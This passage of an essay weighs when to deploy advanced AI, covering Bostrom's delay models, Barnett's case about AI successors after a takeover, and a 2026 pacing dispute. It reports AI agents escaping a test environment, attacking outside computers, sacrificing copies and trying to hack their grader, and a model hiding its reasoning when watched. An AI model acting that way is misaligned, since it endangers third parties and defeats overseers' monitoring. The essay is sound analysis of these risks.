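The best delays are short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. Discounting future years at 3 percent makes some delays much longer. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, for example, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years, and if the risk never falls, it's better not to launch at all. Making life after the launch twice as good makes the best launch dates earlier again.

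Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most once developers have a system that is ready to use, because researchers could then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months after that point, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is long enough to cut the risk nearly in half. His slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" summarizes what he finds when people can also choose the speed of the earlier stage, which is that they often do better to hurry through it and wait at the end.

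In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This reading is partly fair, since Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology exists. But an accelerationist who quoted him would also have to accept a pause just before deployment, when commercial pressure to release would be strongest.

### A break-even rule for one person

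Bostrom's reasoning leads to a simple rule for how much a delay has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile for someone alive today. Let m be her chance of dying during a year's delay, L the number of years she can expect to live after a successful launch, and P the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now. If it does, she can expect (1 − P) × L years. If she waits, she gets roughly one more year of ordinary life, survives it with probability 1 − m, and then faces a smaller risk, P − x. Her expected years are then

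1 + (1 − m) × (1 − P + x) × L.

Setting the two equal gives the break-even risk reduction for one year:

x = (m × (1 − P) − 1/L) / (1 − m).

If m is the world's death rate of 0.75 percent a year, L is 1,400 years and P is 20 percent, x is about 0.53 percentage points. An average person therefore gains from a year's delay if it reduces the risk from 20 percent to below about 19.5 percent. If people could expect to live for 14,000 years instead of 1,400, the break-even figure would rise only to 0.6 points, because they would lose more years of life whether they died before the launch or because of it.

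Bostrom sets m, the annual chance of dying, at 2.5 percent, more than three times the roughly 0.75 percent implied by the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites. He gets 2.5 percent by treating 40 remaining years of life as a constant annual risk. But someone with 40 years left is usually middle-aged or younger and is unlikely to die in the next ten years. His assumption raises the break-even reduction from 0.53 points to about 2, which makes waiting look much more dangerous than it is.

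The effect on his table is large. A 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by 2 points in the first year. If the break-even figure is also about 2 points, waiting is barely worthwhile, which is why he gets a delay of only eight months. If it is 0.53 points, people should wait until the risk is down to about 6 percent, which takes eleven years, or about ten if one accounts for people aging while they wait.

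Averaging also obscures a conflict between the old and the young. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying this year gains from waiting only if the extinction risk falls by more than about 4 points. A healthy 20-year-old needs no reduction this year, because her chance of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner, but this follows only if they would receive the treatment.

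### What happens when future people count

The rule can also include future generations. Suppose they would together enjoy F times as much good life as people now alive would after a successful launch. Extinction would destroy their lives along with ours, but a year's delay would take almost nothing from them if the future is long, as Bostrom showed with his d/T rule. The break-even reduction is then smaller by a factor of about 1 + F. If F is only 10, it falls from 0.53 percentage points to about 0.05.

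Adding future people to the analysis in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weakens the case for haste, whereas the population-counting argument depends on future people strengthening it. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out and says he may consider them in later work. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

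Future people could still give us a reason to hurry if waiting exposed humanity to other dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against the risks that build up while people wait for it. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. His argument, like the accelerationists' best reply to Bostrom's 2003 argument, rests on the danger of waiting, not on the number of lives that a delay postpones.

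Jones counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He admits that many people would disagree. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Someone who gives weight to that difference should accept less risk than his tables allow.

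### Unequal gains

The main results in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner use average consumption, as if everyone received the same share. This can overstate the value of growth. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, if AI doubles everyone's consumption, average welfare rises from 6 to 6.5, and a one-time extinction risk of up to 7.7 percent would be acceptable. If everyone starts with the same consumption and total consumption doubles, but one tenth of the population receives the whole increase, that tenth consumes eleven times as much as before. Average welfare then rises only to 6.09, and the acceptable risk falls to 1.5 percent.

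The other nine-tenths would be taking that risk without benefiting. Averages can't justify this to them, and the models don't account for whether they consent. Bostrom considers differences in age and health, but not who would profit from AI, which he says is beyond the scope of his paper.

### Whether delay makes AI safer

The break-even rule gives the amount by which a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether a delay would reduce risk at all. Jones doesn't model a delay that reduces the risk, and neither do Growiec and Prettner. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that a corrected version showed some pauses to be worthwhile. Bostrom assumes different rates of progress and works out what would follow from each.

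How much a pause improves safety depends on what people do during it. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that only about 400 people worldwide were working on aligning AI in 2022, and that spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was around $50 million in 2020. Both figures have surely grown since then. But a year's pause in building larger models might achieve less than a year of well-funded research without a pause, if the number of safety researchers stayed the same and they lost access to the systems they needed to study. Binder also warns that developers who care mainly about their own survival may respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, which would cancel some of the safety gained.

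Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might exempt military projects, or move development to countries that take fewer precautions. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a leap when it ended. He thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer imposes it on itself and uses some of its lead to make its system safer, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. In a close race, though, it might last only a few months.

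These dangers must be subtracted from the benefit of a pause. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point through better research, but raise it by 0.7 points by shifting work to careless developers. The net reduction of 0.3 points would be too small to justify the pause for the average person alive today, who would need a reduction of 0.53 points. It would be more than enough if future people counted for ten times as much as those now alive. If the shift to careless developers raised the risk by 1.1 points instead, the pause would make extinction more likely, and counting future people would strengthen the case against it.

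## 2025 and 2026: whether artificial minds would make up the numbers

Counting future people strengthens the case for delay only if extinction would leave nobody in their place. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, points out that after an AI takeover, AI systems might take their place. An asteroid that killed everyone would also end civilisation on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would survive and might settle the stars themselves. If their lives were as good as ours, the takeover would still kill the eight billion people alive today, but the universe could hold as many good lives as Bostrom hoped for in "Astronomical Waste".

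Barnett published this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2025, having set out a longer version in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). In a second post, in 2026, he rejected the longtermist argument against speeding up AI. He writes on his own behalf, not for e/acc, and still calls himself an effective altruist. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. He therefore has a financial interest in faster AI, but he was making the argument before the company existed.

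The founders of e/acc, who have no special allegiance to biology, also favour working directly on technologies to hasten the move to non-biological minds. A reader quotes their statement of this view in a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. Unlike them, Barnett asks how much welfare the new minds would have.

### The charge of favouring the species

His argument against the usual case for delay has four premises and a conclusion.

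1. The usual case treats an AI takeover as the loss of nearly all future value.
2. After a takeover, AI systems would probably carry on civilisation, on as large a scale as people could have.
3. The welfare of these systems would count as much as ours.
4. Nobody has shown that their civilisation would contain less welfare than a human one.
5. So people who still treat the takeover as the loss of the whole future must care about the human species for its own sake.

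Barnett calls this preference speciesist, meaning that it gives some beings less weight merely because of their species. He compares a takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, since everyone now alive will die and be replaced anyway. He still thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if their deaths are the main loss, he argues, their chance of longer lives counts too. Citing Jones's model, he thinks people alive today should prefer faster AI if they put the risk of extinction below, say, 15 percent.

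In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares three moral outlooks. On the total view, he thinks delaying AI to make it safer may be worth roughly nothing. For someone who wants above all to preserve the human species, delay is clearly worthwhile. For someone who cares about people alive now, or over the next hundred years, he thinks delay is probably harmful unless the chance of extinction is at least about one in three.

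To show what is wrong with the second outlook, he imagines postponing a cure for ageing by a century, so that billions of people die who could have lived, in return for lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. He treats accepting this trade as typical of people who put the species first. But Bostrom's 2003 rule, which makes no reference to species, also recommends it. A total utilitarian who expected AI successors to have little welfare would accept it too, so whether the trade is worth making depends on premise 4.

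The comparison with generations also understates how violent replacement could be. Parents usually die after raising the children who replace them, without anyone having to kill them. In the Americas, disease and conquest killed most of the earlier inhabitants, and hardly anyone would call the populous, wealthy societies there now just the next generation. Barnett can agree, because he counts the victims' deaths as a terrible loss. Even a successor civilisation large enough to restore the population can't compensate the people it replaced.

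### How good the successors would have to be

Let k be the value of an AI civilisation relative to a human one, where 0 means worthless and 1 means equally good. Barnett's figures, from a reply to a reader, can illustrate how much depends on k. He supposes that the risk of takeover is 2 percent and that a ten-year pause would halve it. He also supposes that about 68 million people whom AI could have saved would die in each year of the pause. Over ten years, that is 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of everyone alive.

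A one-point reduction in the risk saves 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, on average. For them, the pause therefore loses about 600 million more lives than it saves. Now add N future people who would have good lives if humanity survived, and assume that their civilisation lasts so long that a ten-year delay costs them almost nothing. In lives, the balance is

0.01 × (8.2 billion + (1 − k) × N) − 0.68 billion.

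The table takes N to be a trillion, which is as many people as would be born in about 7,700 years at today's rate.

| Value of AI civilisation (k) | Future lives' worth of value saved by the pause | Balance, including people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | +9.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 5 billion | +4.4 billion |
| 0.9 | 1 billion | +0.4 billion |
| 0.95 | 0.5 billion | −0.1 billion |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 billion |

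As k rises, the case for the pause weakens, and once k passes 0.94 the pause does more harm than good. Barnett is therefore right that the value of the successors can decide the matter. But his argument requires that value to be very high, and the larger the future, the higher it must be. With 100 trillion future people, the pause remains worthwhile until k exceeds 0.9994. In a future of that size, if the successors' civilisation were just 1 percent worse than ours would have been, the loss would be equivalent to a trillion lives.

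The last row also depends on his assumption that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If each year of delay led to 3 million deaths, the lower guess, the pause would lose 30 million lives and save 82 million. It would then be worthwhile for people now alive even if k were 1.

Since nobody knows what k is, an expected-value calculation has to use its average. If AI successors are equally likely to be worthless or exactly as good as us, the average is 0.5. For it to be 1, they would have to be equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as us. Barnett thinks an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and he recommends suspending judgement. But suspending judgement isn't the same as setting the average at 1, and his critics offer several reasons to set it lower.

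### Whether anyone would be there

If the successors felt nothing, k would be 0 on most versions of the total view, however many there were. The evidence doesn't justify confidence either way. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" by about 2035.

They consider two ways an AI system might come to matter morally. It might be conscious, or it might plan, reason and choose its actions in a sufficiently rich way. In each case, the capacity must be enough to make a being matter, and AI systems must acquire the computational features that produce it. For consciousness, one candidate feature is a global workspace, a channel through which the specialised parts of a mind share information.

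Long and colleagues don't claim that AI systems definitely are or will be conscious. Some of them consider AI welfare quite likely in the near future. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom they quote, thinks conscious AI is far off and might be impossible, but considers it unwise to dismiss the possibility. This range of opinion is a good reason for AI companies to take precautions, as Long and colleagues recommend, but it is much too wide to support a k of 0.94.

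Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. He points out that many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it probably isn't a rare accident. The inference is reasonable, but both examples are animals with nerve cells and bodies to keep alive, so they are weaker evidence about a system that has neither.

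One reader of his 2024 post suggested why others are less impressed by the octopus. In a common picture of AI risk, intelligence is the ability to find effective means to a goal, which doesn't include consciousness, joy or friendship. An AI could then be better than us at achieving its goals and still have no inner life. The reader doubted this picture, but anyone who accepts it will expect an AI takeover to leave behind something that hardly deserves to be called a civilisation.

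Barnett replies that most arguments for fearing AI assume it will have preferences, so anyone who denies this has less reason to fear a takeover. But a chess program pursues checkmate well enough to beat a grandmaster, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't mind losing. An AI system could likewise be dangerous because it pursues a goal well, even if it has no welfare.

Consciousness may not be enough either. A guest interviewed by Qureshi and Wiblin is inclined to think that consciousness alone doesn't always give a being moral standing, but has no doubt that consciousness combined with emotions or pain does. The philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcan" is a harder case, because it is conscious and thinks as well as we do but never feels pleasure or pain. A galaxy full of Vulcans would add nothing to Sidgwick's total happiness, though it could add a great deal of welfare if welfare consists in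 getting what one wants.

### Whether their lives would be good

Conscious successors might also suffer. A commenter on the 2024 post thought that pain might be too crude to motivate very clever minds, but that fear and stress could still be useful to them at work. A reader responding to the 2025 post feared that an AI spreading through the galaxy would have to split into countless copies, because signals between stars take years. Each copy might be able to suffer, and their values would gradually diverge.

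Suppose the successors have a 50 percent chance of being conscious and, if they are, an 80 percent chance of lives as good as ours and a 20 percent chance of lives as bad as ours are good. Then k is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.3. If bad lives were more likely than good ones, k would be negative and the case for delay would be stronger than in the first row of the table.

This argument is awkward for people who want humans to stay in charge, because humans can mistreat minds too. Long and colleagues note that farming, animal research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates a year, and that people have been slow to accept the evidence that these animals matter. They warn that we could one day use more AI systems than animals. Barnett adds that in a future under human control, most AI systems would exist to produce goods and services, so companies would make them conscious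 or not depending on which was cheaper. The same would be true if AI systems were in charge. If he is right, keeping humans in control would do little to increase the number of happy minds.

He also thinks it's a mistake to assume that humans in control would act as utilitarians. Few people hold the total view. When people deliberately create large numbers of conscious creatures, they usually do so to eat them. Most people would rather protect a forest than replace it with a data centre, even one that could run millions of contented minds.

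His critics answer that most of the value in the future will come from people who set out to create it, not as a by-product of industry. If even a small share of humanity's resources went to people who wanted to make lives go well, they could create more value than all the happiness machines happened to feel while working. We know that some humans want this, but we don't yet know whether any AI would.

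Barnett expects AI systems to resemble us more than this reply suggests, because developers train them largely on human writing. They will probably learn our ideas about what is valuable, so he doubts they will want anything as strange as a universe full of paperclips, the standard example in discussions of AI risk. Even if AI systems did want that, he says, they might be conscious and enjoy making paperclips. A person's desire for a luxury watch is also arbitrary, but satisfying it can still make their life better.

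But learning an idea doesn't mean caring about it, as Barnett admits. A successful fraudster, for example, understands honesty very well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks we are too quick to picture AI systems as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space, pursuing its own version of maximising profit.

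The strongest objection to premise 4 came from a reader who distinguished between kinds of successor. The case for delay concerns AIs that would seize control by force, not a random sample of possible AIs. An AI willing to kill eight billion people to get what it wanted would care little about the welfare of others, and there is no reason to expect it to treat its own copies or creations any better. A civilisation that people and AI systems built together after long reflection might be wonderful, but a hurried race without pauses risks producing an AI that takes over by force instead.

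Other readers argued that a pause would still let people hand control to AI successors later, if research showed that those successors would live better than we do, whereas nobody could reverse a takeover. Barnett answers that this assumes human judgement is the right one to preserve, and that people might refuse to hand over control even if they should. He has a point, because the option is worthless if people would never use it. But it has value if there is any reasonable chance that they would, and a takeover by force would give humanity no comparable chance to choose.

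### Taking humanity's side

Some readers accepted the charge of favouring humans. One was happy to value human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another said that people have to judge the future by human values because they have no others. We share genes and a culture with the next generation, so they will care about much of what we care about. We also have obligations to them, just as earlier generations had to us.

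Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in this argument to hear how arbitrary it sounds. He accepts some partiality, and says he cares more about his family, his friends and people now alive than an impartial utilitarian would. But he rejects loyalty to a species as an abstract category, which he compares to a nationalist's concern for his nation over the people who live in it.

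Few of Barnett's opponents seem loyal to a category in that sense. One pointed out that many longtermists would welcome a future populated by emulated humans, which are minds copied from human brains and run on computers, even though they would have no human genes. Barnett replies that this merely widens the favoured species to include its copies. But a copy of your grandmother would remember you and worry about your health, and those are better reasons to care what happens to her than the category she belongs to. Some AI systems might share enough of our concerns to deserve similar loyalty, so this kind of partiality can favour humanity without excluding everything that isn't human.

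Another defence is that most living people want humanity to continue, as the gloom of the film *Children of Men*, in which women can no longer have babies, suggests. Barnett answers that if people cared very much about distant generations, they would save far more for them. This is weak evidence, because people can care a great deal about humanity's survival and still not save for it, knowing that no household's savings would noticeably change the chance of extinction.

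He also offers a thought experiment. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and dies peacefully, and then sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and then new humans take over. Most people would surely choose the first, which shows that they don't value humanity's survival above everything else. But the two futures also differ in how long and how well the present generation lives, and in how it dies. To find out how much people value humanity's survival, he would have to keep those things the same in both.

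People who are partial to humanity have to concede that impartial utilitarianism alone doesn't make an AI takeover as bad as an asteroid if the successors might flourish. But they can still count every future human life in full and give the successors less weight, which has the same effect on the calculation as a low k. Barnett's charge then describes their view correctly but doesn't show that it is mistaken.

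Readers who hold Narveson's early view can ignore k altogether, because on that view neither missing humans nor missing machines count as a loss.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Barnett's other argument doesn't depend on the successors being any good. He thinks we have very little idea which actions today would make the world better over millions or billions of years, so we should judge AI mainly by what it does for people living now. He also objects that if there could be more than 10^23 future people and each of them counts, then everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison, and he won't take seriously a moral theory with that result.

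Anyone who accepts this objection has to give up the population-counting argument too. If we can't tell whether building advanced AI in 2030 instead of 2040 would lead to more good lives or fewer in a million years, we can't say that each second of delay loses ten trillion of them. The 10^23 possible future people are then too numerous and distant to justify either caution or haste. Barnett is consistent because he bases his case for speed on people alive today. An accelerationist would be inconsistent to use his objection against longtermism while also arguing that delay loses trillions of descendants.

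In everyday life, it makes sense to ignore unknowable effects. Someone who stops to help a stranger with a pram may change when two other people meet, and so change who is born for centuries afterwards. These effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they give her no reason to walk past. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett also considers the possibility that the effects of our actions "wash out" over time. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that later events will cancel an effect, it lasts about a century on average, even if civilisation lasts a billion years.

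The effects of a delay seem especially likely to fade, since developers may catch up, and after a thousand years nobody may be able to tell that there was a pause. But human extinction would be permanent. If there are no people in 2100, there will be none in 2200, and we can know this without forecasting anything else about the twenty-second century. So the objection from unpredictability weakens the count of lives lost to delay more than the count of lives lost to extinction.

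Barnett could reply that we still can't predict whether human extinction caused by AI would be bad in the long run, since the AI might do better than we would. That is true if his first argument works, but then his second argument depends on the first. The second argument would have no force against someone who wanted to delay a technology that made deadly viruses easier to build, because viruses wouldn't build a civilisation to replace ours.

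He also warns against basing policy on evidence that only slightly favors one side. If a 51 percent chance that delay is beneficial were enough to justify a pause, governments might have to reverse their policy whenever someone published a new estimate. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to accelerating on weak evidence. One reader thought that ignorance about what AI systems will want is a reason to wait, since researchers could use the time to find out. This is sensible if they can make progress and few lives are lost by waiting.

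A takeover in 2035 would also kill children who haven't been born yet, and a morality that ignored them would be very strange. Counting everyone born within Barnett's own cut-off of a hundred years would add about 13 billion people at today's birth rate. If the pause also saves one in a hundred of them, its benefit rises from 82 million lives to about 210 million, still far below his figure of 680 million deaths.

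But that comparison depends on a risk of only 2 percent, and Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. If the risk were 20 percent and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would save 820 million of the people alive today, on average. That is more than the 680 million who would die while waiting, even if AI could have saved all of them and no future person counted.

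## July to December 2026: the argument in the dispute over pacing AI

Barnett and his readers argued about a ten-year pause, which nobody was planning. In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked for a much shorter delay of a year or two.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs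 OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, called for pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could let developers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the harm that delaying AI could cause. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His father's death is a strong example for accelerationists, but it concerns a patient who was alive and waiting for a cure, not people who will never be born.

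According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down anyway. The first is that AI systems have begun helping to build their successors, which could make progress much faster. The second is that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's did could build a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

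He proposes three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with other governments, including China's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

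### What accelerationists answered

Verdon's interview with Manifold appeared in July, so it isn't a reply to Amodei, but it covers much of the same ground. Verdon said nobody can estimate the opportunity cost of "killing AI in the womb", because AI produces other technologies and can improve itself. That phrase describes a permanent stop rather than a two-year delay. If nobody can estimate the benefits, it is also impossible to show that they outweigh the risk.

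He also compared AI to the stock market, where people who stay out keep their money safe but only those who take calculated risks get rich. The comparison works for risks an investor can survive. Suppose someone stakes her whole fortune every year on a bet that doubles it nine times out of ten and otherwise wipes it out. On average her money grows by 80 percent a year, but she has only about a one-in-three chance of having any left after ten years, and about a one-in-200 chance after fifty. Sensible investors avoid such bets by never staking everything at once.

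Near the end of the interview, one of the hosts asked Verdon whether he would want China to keep going or pause as well if the United States paused frontier AI. He didn't state a preference, but said that even if the two countries made a deal, they would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside". He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he considers purely destructive, and said that the most stable arrangement is one in which nobody's AI is far ahead of anyone else's.

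Verdon accepted that some regulation of AI might eventually be right, but thought it best to have none "until we figure out how, how this technology truly works". Amodei also starts from the premise that we don't understand how AI works, but concludes that developers should slow down. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company that slows down voluntarily isn't regulating anyone, but Verdon would presumably object once companies and governments began to coordinate.

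Some accelerationists may want pacing. On 22 September the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, an essay subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Rao presents going slowly as a way of going fast, adapting a military saying about how hurrying causes mistakes that waste more time than hurrying saves.

One way this could be true is if pacing prevented an accident that would otherwise lead governments to ban AI. Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI risk, imagines such an accident in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. In his scenario, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month, two million die, and the American and Chinese presidents meet to stop it from happening again. Suppose a disaster like this would lead to a 20-year ban. If a year of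 pacing made the disaster 5 percentage points less likely, it would save a year on average, which would make up for the year lost. Any larger reduction would bring advanced AI sooner on average. An accelerationist could accept this reasoning without worrying about extinction. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* includes an opposing claim in its list of arguments against slowing down, that faster work on capabilities might make progress smoother.

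Most of the political replies to Amodei were about winning the AI race. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back and protect an American monopoly. Before the dispute began, Andreessen's firm had taken a similar position to Trump's in an essay on its website that called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest single risk.

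People who did mention lives meant the lives of people alive now. Verdon thinks that spreading AI widely would save many lives by preventing wars between a few very powerful systems. The topics listed for ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode about the essay, include a reply by the investor David Sacks and the cancer cures that would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so if AI cured every case as soon as it arrived, that pause would lead to about 15 million deaths. None of these replies includes people who would never exist because AI came late, so anyone making the population-counting argument has to answer Amodei separately.

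### One year and two years

The table below shows the loss from a one-year or two-year delay, and how many percentage points the delay would have to take off the risk of catastrophe to make up for that loss. In every row, AI that arrives without a delay has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, AI successors have no value, and developers don't catch up after a delay.

The row for future people uses Bostrom's biological count of 10^23 people alive at any one time, each living for a century, and a fixed end date a billion years from now. Later lives count as much as earlier ones.

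The calculation counts only people alive now and weights every year of life equally. It assumes that 0.75 percent of them die in each year of waiting and that a successful launch gives each survivor another 1,400 years on average.

In the case where growth is slowed permanently, pacing never ends. Progress that would have taken ten years takes eleven in the one-year columns and twelve in the two-year columns, and the same ratios apply to all later progress. The value of each year rises linearly, either until the end of the billion years or until it reaches a ceiling, which it would have reached after 1,000 years without pacing.

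| What counts | Cost of one year | Points needed | Cost of two years | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people, total view | 8 × 10^20 lives | 0.00000008 | 1.6 × 10^21 lives | 0.00000016 |
| People alive now | up to 60 million deaths | 0.53 | up to 120 million deaths | 1.07 |
| Growth slowed permanently, no ceiling | 9% of all future value | 8 | 17% of all future value | 16 |
| Growth slowed permanently, with a ceiling | 40 years at the ceiling | 0.000004 | 80 years at the ceiling | 0.000008 |

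The number of future lives lost to a delay is enormous, but Bostrom's d/T rule implies that almost any improvement in safety would make up for the loss. Even if civilisation lasted only 1,000 years, a two-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by 0.16 percentage points, which is less than would be needed to justify it for people alive now.

An accelerationist can therefore use future people as an argument against Amodei only if a slowdown makes growth permanently slower and growth has no ceiling. The "year or two" he asks for is temporary, so it doesn't fit that case. But in a second essay, in November, he also proposed working towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If nobody ever lifted such a limit, the loss could be very large.

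For people alive now, whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous AI is to begin with. By the same formula, a two-year delay that halved the risk would be worthwhile if the risk started above about 2.7 percent. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the risk would have to start above about 12 percent. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* mentions an engineer who resigned from Anthropic and who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade at more than 10 percent.

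The figure of 60 million deaths a year is also a maximum. With the lower guess of 3 million, a two-year delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.07 percentage points.

Anthropic has promised a much shorter delay than either. In his November essay, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. If six 14-day waits held back all of AI's benefits for 84 days, up to 14 million people would die waiting, and the waits would have to reduce the risk by about 0.12 points. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's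 researchers could keep working with older models.

Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. Their disagreement depends on how much developers would learn from each extra month, so the break-even figures can't settle it.

### Whether the time would make AI safer

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, how well they understand their inner workings, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His proposal only works if the risk can change, because waiting can't reduce a fixed risk. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts,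 without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risk very small.

Accelerationists can reply that safety research needs frontier models, so slowing the development of those models also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they give two reasons to believe this: results from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems can do some of the safety research.

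Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause came too early, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or carry out long tasks. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Amodei says today's models are an almost endless gold mine of insight. Pacing also leaves researchers free to use them. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use and study the existing ones.

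How much this helps depends on how much safety research relies on newer models. Suppose safety research at the normal pace would remove 4 points of risk a year, and three-quarters of that progress requires newer models. A year spent studying existing models would still remove 1 point, nearly twice what people alive now need. If nine-tenths of the progress required newer models, the year would remove only 0.4 points, which isn't enough for people alive now but is far more than enough if future people count.

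Existing models clearly have problems that researchers could study during a delay. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Such behaviour by a model also makes it hard to know whether a delay has worked, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test.

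Verdon thinks worrying about disaster makes it more likely. He calls this "hyperstition", a belief that helps to make itself true, and compares it to scientists who study dangerous viruses and let one escape. He blames a developer's troubles with its models on training them for cyber warfare. This has some merit. In ChinaTalk's episode, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says it isn't surprising that a model told to hack does so. But scientists who stopped thinking about leaks altogether would be less likely to prevent one. The virus example supports better laboratories and fewer reckless experiments, which are among the things Amodei wants to use the time for.

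The value of a delay also depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes both sides. Ramez Naam, a sceptic, argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further improvement takes much more computing power and money. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration. If METR is right, developers may have little time between noticing a dangerous system and building a much more dangerous one, so leaving the delay until later would be risky. They can wait until the danger is closer if Naam is right.

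Naam's view is awkward for accelerationists too. In August, thezvi observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of slowing down want AI to go fast but imagine progress that is "not all that fast". Expecting AI to improve gradually is a reason to fear it less, but it also weakens the claim that a year's delay would lead to tens of millions of deaths.

### Whether rivals would slow down

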